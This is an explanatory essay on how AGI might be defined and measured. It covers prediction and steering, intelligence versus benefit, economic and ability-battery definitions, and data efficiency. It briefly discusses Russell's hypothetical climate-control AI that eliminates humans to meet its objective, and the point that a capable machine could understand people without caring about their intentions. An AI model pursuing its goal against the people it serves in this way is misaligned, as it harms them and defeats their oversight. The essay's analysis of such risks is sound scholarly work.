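Chen's conclusion about AI seems less secure. He distinguishes reactive prediction, such as seeing a truck coming and jumping aside, from spontaneous prediction, which means imagining future events unprompted and revising expectations as one learns more. He thinks commercial AI agents mostly react and have no concept of their own benefit, so they can't count as intelligent. But a model that can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, as Astra did, appears to be testing and revising expectations over many moves.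 This doesn't show that the model benefits. However, Chen allows people to benefit by helping a family or cause they value, so an AI that valued its user's success might benefit too, if anyone could establish that it valued anything.

### Why good predictors agree and good steerers need not

Yudkowsky and Soares also divide intelligence into two kinds of work, prediction and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts tomorrow's share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, though neither works much like a brain.

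Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction has a more or less objective standard. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of blue sky and a 20% chance of grey, and is scored by the probability they gave to what happened. If they report their beliefs honestly, they score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the grey days.) If they claim to be 100% sure of blue, they average 0.8, so this rule encourages false confidence.

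Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes the incentive to exaggerate. With base 2, honest reporting averages about −0.72, while claiming 90% averages about −0.79. Claiming 100% scores minus infinity on the first grey day. This score is surprisal with the sign reversed. Other rules also encourage honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that only the logarithm gives the same total whether a forecaster treats the sky's colour and the ground's wetness as one question or two.

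Two predictors with the same information should give increasingly similar answers as they improve, because their forecasts are checked against the same reality. Nearly any good method of predicting the view from a window will predict a blue, grey or black sky. But predictors only converge on questions they both try to answer, so the fast learner and the cloud-watcher could both be excellent predictors and have almost no predictions in common.

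Steering has no equivalent standard, because someone first has to specify the destination. Two opposing generals may be equally skilled but want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anyone who pursues some outcomes over others either behaves inefficiently or acts as if they had probabilities and a utility function, which assigns a number to how much they want each outcome. For example, someone who preferred tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pennies poorer. The theorem rules out such circular preferences for anyone who behaves efficiently, but it allows any consistent ones.

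The umbrella formula shows how much this freedom matters. Suppose the fast learner enjoys getting wet. It can still predict rain just as easily, but its best policy is to leave the umbrella at home every day, with or without the cue. Its improvement and score are therefore both zero, although its learning hasn't changed.

Steering skill can be measured once the destination is fixed. An instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go. However, more data and computing power can correct a system's mistaken predictions without changing what it is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't avoid this problem by building a machine that only predicts. Good predictions may require experiments, which involves steering. For example, a scientist who finds halfway through building an apparatus that it needs stronger magnets has to change the plan.

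The theorem allows a brilliant machine with horrible goals, just as it allows a brilliant person with horrible goals. It doesn't show which goals a real machine is likely to have, because that depends on how people build it.

### Beneficial to whom?

In February 2021, the computer scientists Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute took opposite sides in The Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*. Much of their disagreement comes from their different definitions of intelligence.

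Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, whether those objectives are good or bad. He traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, he calls machines beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve "our objectives". He warns that a machine could be highly intelligent but not beneficial because people gave it the wrong objective.

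Mitchell had already criticised one of Russell's examples, a superintelligent climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level by eliminating the human population. In a newspaper article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) replied that such a machine would lack the "common sense, values and social judgment without which general intelligence cannot exist". She thinks human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that emotions and apparently irrational biases may be part of what makes it general. In her view, a machine's goals would develop along with its other abilities as it took part in human society, so nobody could simply insert a goal.

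Mitchell borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suspected in 1979 that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Human neurons do very fast calculations, but people can't use them to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might be similarly unable to use its own circuits for sums. Modern systems can get round this by running a calculator program, as people do, so the example no longer seems a strong reason to expect machines to share human limitations. She acknowledges that she can't prove her broader claim.

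Either of them could be right about the climate machine under the distillation proposal, depending on what benefit means. Suppose the machine needs 10 days of data to find its plan, which is worth 100 by its own objective and −1,000 to people. It scores 10 if benefit means achieving the machine's goals, but −100 if it means human good. On the human-good definition, a machine that needed 1,000 days to find the same plan would score −1, and so would rank as more intelligent than the one that needed 10. Counting every negative score as zero would avoid that result, but the faster machine would then score no higher than a rock.

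Ordinary usage mostly favours Russell, since people talk about evil geniuses and clever burglars without sensing a contradiction. But Mitchell can point to the definition of superintelligence she quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which includes "general wisdom and social skills". A machine that wiped out its owners to fix the climate would seem to lack that wisdom.

Choosing between the two uses of the word wouldn't settle everything, because Mitchell also makes the factual claim that great ability can't exist without humanlike values. Splitting intelligence into prediction and steering helps assess that claim. To outwit people, a machine would have to predict them well, so it would probably understand what they meant by their instructions, which supports her point about common sense. But it doesn't follow that the machine would care what they meant. A con artist has to understand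 what victims want, and uses that knowledge against them. Con artists share most human desires, though, so they are weak evidence about a machine that shares none.

Mitchell's other argument in the debate, which doesn't depend on the definition, was that superintelligence was not a short-term risk because "we are far from reaching that stage", as the Computing Community Consortium's summary quotes her. In her 2019 article she had expected generally intelligent AI to take "many decades, if not centuries", a forecast that now looks much less likely to be right.

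Even the agent's own benefit can be ambiguous. In the debate, Russell used the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his family. The wish achieved Midas's stated goal but harmed his welfare, so an evaluator's verdict would depend on which of the two was scored. Some useful systems, such as weather models, have no goals of their own. The natural reading of "beneficial" for a weather model is that it benefits whoever uses the forecast, and that person might be using it to plan a burglary.

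Putting benefit into the definition creates another problem. A participant in the online discussion *Intelligence measures an agent’s ability to achieve goals* objects that if intelligence means success, more of it is good for the agent by definition. People could then never find that greater intelligence had left a thinker worse off, because they would have to call any harmful increase in memory or reasoning a loss of intelligence. If benefit means human good, the statement that more intelligent machines will be good for humanity also becomes true by definition. It would not reassure anyone about an actual machine, because nobody could call the machine intelligent until they knew whether it had done people good.

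## Intelligence as matching people across many tasks

Many of the companies and researchers who talk about AGI consider a machine generally intelligent if it performs as well as people across a wide range of tasks, however it acquired its skills. Unlike definitions that depend on benefit, this one can be applied without deciding whose benefit counts. Its supporters disagree about which tasks to include and which people to compare the machine with.

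### Economic definitions and a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, tasks count if they have economic value, so nobody has to list the abilities that make up a mind. But the charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, hours worked or money earned.

The vagueness of "AGI" became a practical problem when OpenAI signed a contract with Microsoft that depended on the term. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) explains that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits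 its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

A profit threshold is easier to check than the charter's phrase, but profit is a poor guide to intelligence. As Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI*, narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions. The test could also miss capable machines. If five companies had equally capable ones, competition might keep each company's profits far below $100 billion.

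In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI, so less now depended on the panel's decision. On 27 April 2026, the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets the new terms the same way.

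### A battery of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose the abilities to test from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of factor analysis. The theory has the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard list has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They turned the rest into ten domains, with separate domains for storing long-term memories and retrieving them.

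Each domain is worth 10 points, which they divide among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people believe 2, planning 1, and adapting to unstated rules 1. The ten domain scores add up to an AGI score out of 100. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
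|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits flights and a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
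| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for maths but none for storing memories. Both models also got none of the 4 retrieval points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements such as an account of a campaign Napoleon never fought.

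The battery describes tasks and gives examples, but graders judge for themselves whether a system can do each task, so two graders could reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because a fixed set of questions would be easier to train for and go out of date sooner. As of August 2026, the battery's website still had scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so these scores can't settle arguments about newer models.

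The battery also doesn't judge models by performance alone. Many models make up for poor memory with a long context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), or search the web for facts they can't reliably recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they hide weaknesses. But someone who cared only about results would give full marks to a model that looked up yesterday's conversation in a saved transcript, just as they would to a person who checked a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that long contexts take a lot of computation and don't work for tasks that last days or weeks. If so, a test lasting several weeks would reveal the weakness without any rule against workarounds.

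### How an average can hide a zero

Suppose three AI assistants take tests in four domains, each marked out of 100:

| Assistant | Knowledge | Maths | Reasoning | Storing memories | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 56 |

A and B have the same average, although B forgets every instruction by the next morning. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives B zero because B's memory score is zero. However, it gives C 56, although C remembers only slightly more than B. Which formula is better depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses in the intended work. For example, B might be the best choice for checking a proof this afternoon but useless for running a month-long project.

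Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall while having a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but makes it stricter. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the general formula is:

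AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores matter more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati averages the results over every value of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The 58% is GPT-5's total in an earlier version of the battery's results.

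GPT-5's final score of 24% depends partly on an arbitrary setting. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With ten domains, making that number 1,000 times as large would roughly double the 16%. Fourati also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support because the two percentages measure different things.

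Giving every domain equal weight also involves arbitrary choices, because the score depends on how someone divides the abilities into domains. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated storing and retrieving memories as two halves of one domain, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

### Levels and profiles

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates a system by depth, meaning how well it performs compared with people, and by breadth, meaning the range of tasks it can do. According to Aguilera Briones, the researchers put leading language models on the first level, "Emerging AGI". They thought a higher level, "Competent AGI", was closest to what most people meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached it.

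Krakauer reports instead that they classed current systems as "Competent" narrow AI. The two accounts are compatible if a model can be "Competent" at some tasks but only "Emerging" across the whole range. One advantage of levels is that nobody has to name the day AGI arrives. But someone still has to decide how to rate a system that beats most people at nearly every task and fails completely at an important one.

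*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) describes another framework, which Google DeepMind introduced in March 2026. A summary by Endigest lists its ten abilities as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Examiners would test an AI on each ability, collect results from a demographically representative sample of people, and see where the AI falls in the human range. This produces a profile of separate scores, so a zero in one ability stays visible. Many of the tests don't exist yet, and Google DeepMind launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for designing them.

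The choice of people matters as much as the choice of tasks, because a machine could easily meet the lowest standard and fail the highest. A representative sample of people is a lower standard than Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets a much higher one. The Italian newspaper il Giornale reports that he prefers the term "powerful AI", for systems more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields.

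### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In their *Nature* article, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks start from an informal definition, quoted by Daily Nous, that a system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They look for breadth across areas such as maths, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each area. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either.

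Erika Johnson, in their university's account of the article, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent creative work. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best language models already meet the first two, and that demanding the third would exclude nearly all humans.

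Their main argument is that people judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and to be consistent should judge machines the same way. They also reject the objection that machines learn slowly, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who needed one year. Chollet could accept that and still call the faster learner more intelligent.

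In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that it is reasonable to treat people and machines differently, because we know that a person's answers come from a human brain. He compared this to shoppers, who can usually recognise real fruit at a glance but would be right to look more closely if they learned that somebody was selling convincing imitations. The comparison works if intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. But Chen and colleagues define intelligence by what a system can do, so Maudlin is in effect rejecting their definition.

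Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that predicting tokens, the known mechanism of language models, is enough to explain their behaviour. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully explain. This standard seems too strict. A machine that its engineers understood completely could never meet it, however capable it was, and neither could people if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely.

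Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI. They say the term referred to robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations. In one study they cite, language models' ratings of news sources often agreed with people's, but people tended to withhold judgment when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident verdicts. They also cite medical research in which models stayed accurate without key inputs but became unstable after small changes to the test.

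Chen and colleagues can't dismiss this evidence as only about mechanism, because overconfidence and instability affect what a system can do. But the studies date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

The two human standards also give conflicting results. GPT-5, released about six months before the *Nature* article, could do maths at an expert level, but it scored 57% on the battery, far short of "almost all". A blog post replying to the article, *Turing cycles* (2026), calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. GPT-5's scores of 10 for maths and 0 for storing memories fit the "grab bag" description.

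### The dispute after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, asked several researchers what they thought. Their answers follow their definitions:

| Who | Definition | Has AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, according to its charter | Perhaps, or soon |
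| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | Being able to attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however well | Yes, with the first large language models |
| Joscha Bach, California Institute for Machine Consciousness | Learning and reasoning much better than people, with a smaller system and less reading | No |
| Ben Goertzel, SingularityNET Foundation | Handling new domains and finding new solutions | No |

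Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate. A pocket calculator has superhuman skill but is narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He thinks predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language can attempt almost anything. Because his definition of AGI depends on generality rather than skill, Astra's improvements make no difference to whether AGI has arrived under it.

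Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only things he could do himself, though it does them faster. But someone who could do everything Goertzel does, and faster, would outperform him at much of his work. So Goertzel's experience with Astra is some evidence for AGI under OpenAI's charter, at least for the tasks he tried, even though it left him unconvinced.

The two sides also disagree about who changed the meaning of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think people have lowered the standard so that current models can meet it. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or consciousness. Both could be right, since some groups may have lowered the standard while others raised it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer seems to give either company a reason to prefer one meaning, although a claim to have built AGI may still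 attract investors.

### Does the target keep moving?

Under an economic definition, whether a machine counts as AGI can change even if the machine doesn't. Suppose an economy has two kinds of paid work, bookkeeping worth $60 billion a year and nursing worth $40 billion. A machine that outperforms people only at bookkeeping does so at 60% of the work by value, so it counts as AGI. If cheap automated bookkeeping then reduces the value of that work to $10 billion, bookkeeping makes up only 20% of the total, and the machine no longer qualifies.

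A defender could fix the list of work at a date such as 2018, when OpenAI published its charter. That would keep the verdict stable, but the list would become less relevant as new jobs appeared.

This problem affects the ability battery less, because reasoning remains an ability even when its price falls. The battery's standard can still shift, because some of its questions cover current affairs and popular culture, and because educated adults increasingly work with AI tools. If the person in the comparison may use an AI assistant, a machine has to beat a human and a machine working together. Anyone who compares machines with people therefore needs to specify which people, in which year and with which tools, much as economists state which year's prices they are using.

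### Can developers train for one task at a time?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that companies increasingly train models on benchmarks, or on artificial data that closely resemble them, so scores rise faster than real-world ability. Someone who cares only about performance can reply that people also study for exams, and that a machine trained for every task in a job can do the job.

That reply depends on how examiners choose the tasks. Suppose a job involves 1,000 tasks and a developer has trained a model for 100 of them. The model scores 100% if the examiner uses those 100, but it will score about 10% if the examiner picks 100 of the 1,000 at random and the model has learned nothing else. As a similar precaution, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or replacing them with different ones of the same kind.

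Random selection still can't test for tasks that nobody has put on the list, such as a new kind of job that might require a skill no examiner had thought of. Chollet's definition deals with this by measuring how efficiently a system learns, whereas a performance test can't cover a new task until that task exists. This limitation matters more to someone forecasting what a machine will do in ten years than to an employer who needs to know whether it can do today's work.

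### Physical and social ability

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure "the capabilities of the mind" rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. The boundary is not entirely consistent, since they include sight, hearing and even moving a mouse pointer. Chen and colleagues defend a similar exclusion with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

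In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues defined AGI by the tasks humans can do, but then dismissed the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, their definition includes it. They could reply that the definition requires only "almost all" such tasks, but they would then need to explain how many tasks a machine may fail.

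*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives sensory and motor ability half of the total score for generality. The other half is the average score for quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system with perfect reasoning and no sensory or motor ability would score 50%. This seems to give the body too much weight for a measure of intelligence, because a person who became paralysed could lose much of their score without thinking any less well.

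Social ability is harder to exclude because it is plainly mental. Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across their domains, so knowledge includes some empathy and vision includes recognising facial expressions. GPT-5 got both of the 2 points for working out what other people believe, which come from questions such as whether a shopper is likely to know that a sealed can contains mouldy crisps. Answering correctly requires keeping track of what someone else knows, but a nurse, for example, also has to notice that a patient is frightened and decide what to say. Google DeepMind's framework at least gives social cognition a separate place in the profile.

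A machine could score 100% on the test battery from Hendrycks and colleagues and still lack the physical skills needed to replace a nurse, such as changing a bandage. They use a different term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

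## How much data people and machines need to learn

If intelligence is the ability to learn from little data, today's AI models may be much less intelligent than their test scores suggest. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the best models need up to a million times as much data as people do. He thinks developers have improved models mostly by giving them more and better data, and have made little progress in getting them to learn more efficiently.

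### The case for a huge gap

Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words in 18 years, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and a ratio of one million would require 200 trillion. Alibaba has disclosed that it trained its open model Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, or 180,000 times the person's total.

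Patel's other examples are physical skills. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complicated, open-ended work. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as practice.

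That looks about right for Tesla, whose customers have driven roughly 10 billion miles with its software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the waking hours in a 16-year-old's life. Waymo's roughly 200 million miles on public roads equal only about 70 times those waking hours, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

Patel thinks models also need far more data for each additional skill. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for tasks as narrow as tidying Word documents. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt it thousands of times. Patel bases his claim on job listings and the revenue of the companies that supply the data, not on an experiment, so it is hard to say how large this part of the gap is.

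### What unlimited parameters would save

One reply to Patel is that current models are simply too small. He counts about 100 trillion synapses in a human brain and roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model, and larger models need less data to reach the same loss (their average surprisal on new text). His answer relies on a formula from the study that introduced Chinchilla, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

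L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A, B, α and β are constants estimated from several hundred training runs. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

A larger model reduces only the term with N in it. Even with infinitely many parameters, the data term would remain.

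How much data this saves depends on the relative size of the parameter term and the data term. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so 1% more parameters adds as much computation as 1% more data. If a developer has divided the computation in the best way, both increases must reduce the loss equally, or the developer could reduce it further by shifting computation from one to the other. Adding 1% more parameters shrinks the parameter term by about 0.34%, and adding 1% more data shrinks the data term by about 0.28%. The parameter term and the data term must therefore be in the ratio 0.28 to 0.34.

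Suppose the parameter and data terms of the loss are 0.28 and 0.34. Unlimited parameters would remove the 0.28, so the data term could rise to 0.62, or 1.82 times its old value, without increasing the loss. Because the data term is inversely proportional to the 0.28th power of the amount of data, the developer would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). The general formula for this reduction is ((α + β) ÷ α)^(1/β), where α is 0.34 and β is 0.28 in this example.

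Patel's figure of about ten is therefore correct for these constants. That factor would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 6,000-fold. Going from 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion would save a factor of only about 4.5.

The published constants are not very reliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the formula's predictions. The reported uncertainty was so small that it would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the Chinchilla team probably ran fewer than 500. The argument from size still fails with better constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the formula to another collection of web text with both exponents equal to 0.3527. With those exponents, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 7.1. A reduction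 by a factor of 50,000 would require two equal exponents of about 0.064.

The 8.5 also applies only to models that divide their computing budget optimally between parameters and data, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train a smaller model on much more data because it is cheaper to run. For a model with 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same formula gives a saving of about 200. Patel's limit is therefore too low for many real models, though 200 is still far below 50,000.

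The shape of the formula is more doubtful than its constants. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a formula in which parameters and data interact predicts the results of new training runs better, in most cases, than one that just adds the two terms. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Chinchilla's formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger computing budgets. The 8.5 depends on the most extreme extrapolation, to an infinite number of parameters, so it is a rough guide to how current methods behave. It can't show what other training methods could achieve.

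### What counts as data, and as skill?

Some people argue that the gap comes mostly from comparing an educated person with an untrained network. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players couldn't recognise things like ladders and enemies. The time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. In a smaller version of the game, most of these changes hardly affected a learning program, which had no prior knowledge of what ladders were for. Much of people's speed therefore came from what they already knew.

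The opponents also think that size explains much of the gap in driving. A Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, a model of that size is about 3,000 times smaller than a brain, and a small model needs more data to make up for its size. Machines can also learn quickly when they practise within their own predictions. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to predict a game and uses those predictions to plan, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. On one of the others, a detective game with few rewards, it scored about 100, compared with about 70,000 for humans.

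Patel's side has a stricter version of the driving example, in which a machine spends 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours of driving practice. No existing general-purpose learning program could drive as well as a person after that. The opponents can answer that the model would be too big for a car or too expensive to train, but nobody has shown that it would drive that well even without those limits.

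#### Evolution

Patel argues against counting evolution as a very long period of training before birth, because the human genome is too small to contain a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a full byte per letter.) A model with 5 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 10 terabytes, over 13,000 times as much. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for learning and good goals for the learner to pursue.

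The genome is too small to hold a large store of inherited facts, but even a short prior such as "the points lie on a straight line" can save a lot of data. So far, researchers have had only modest success using priors to reduce the data language models need. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules. It then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

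Whether to count evolution as part of the data people learn from depends on the question. A comparison of how a newborn and a training program learn should leave it out, along with the decades of research behind the program. An estimate of how much experience it took to produce an efficient learner from nothing should include it. Chollet's formula treats what evolution provided as priors, so it would reduce people's advantage without counting every ancestor's experience as data.

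#### Sight and hearing

Patel accepts that including sensory experience would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would still have received about 100 to 1,000 times as much data.

Counting data in bits can reverse the comparison, so that a child receives more than a language model. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, which each carry roughly 10 bits a second. After the overlap between the two eyes is discounted, a child receives about 2,400 trillion bits by the age of 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 160 trillion bits, at four bits per token. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

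Patel objects that blind or deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. This is a strong reply, because vision supplies nearly all of the raw sensory data, yet people blind from birth learn language and maths. Most of that data therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence. He is less convincing when he adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words. Sign languages are full languages, and a deaf child in a signing family may take in as many words as a hearing child.

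#### Learning within a prompt

Models often learn to use an invented notation from a single example in a prompt, or a programming tool from its manual. A commenter on Patel's essay suggested that models might need much less data than people to learn a language from a prompt. On this view, the long training run corresponds to evolution and childhood, and the prompt corresponds to a lesson.

*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of learning. Ordinary training is slow but can teach a network almost anything. A network trained on many related tasks can learn another one from very few examples, but only within the domain it trained on. If language models are similar, they do learn quickly within a prompt, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are some evidence of this, but they may not learn as quickly on tasks very different from their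 training. A fair comparison with people would also have to test retention. A person who learns some grammar on Monday can build on it on Friday, while a model usually keeps nothing from a prompt once the session ends.

#### The same level of skill

A comparison of data efficiency should hold skill constant, but Patel's headline figures don't. A model trained on trillions of tokens knows more law, medicine and programming languages than any 18-year-old. The same commenter pointed out that people are worse than language models at predicting the next token. A person might never match a model at that skill, however much they read. Another reader observed that a small reduction in loss could produce a large jump in useful ability, so a limit on the data needed to reach a certain loss doesn't translate directly into a limit for any particular skill.

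### Training on as many words as a child hears

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving models about as much language as a child gets and then testing both on the same skill. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, is based on this idea. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that children learn language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Entrants train a model under a limit of 10 million or 100 million words. The fourth challenge keeps those limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

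The main test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep", and the model is right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%.

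If each tenfold increase in data kept adding five points, the model would reach 90% at about 600 million words. That is about 12 times the 50 million words a child has heard by age five, when several studies find adult-like grammar. This suggests a much smaller gap for everyday grammar than Patel's headline figure, but two scores are a weak basis for extrapolation, and the next five points may well be harder to gain.

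Models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", but small models tend to follow the simpler rule of moving the first. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such constructions. On forming questions, it did little better than chance, even when trained on 50 million words. Children master these constructions, so the gap between how much data children and models need to learn them could be very large.

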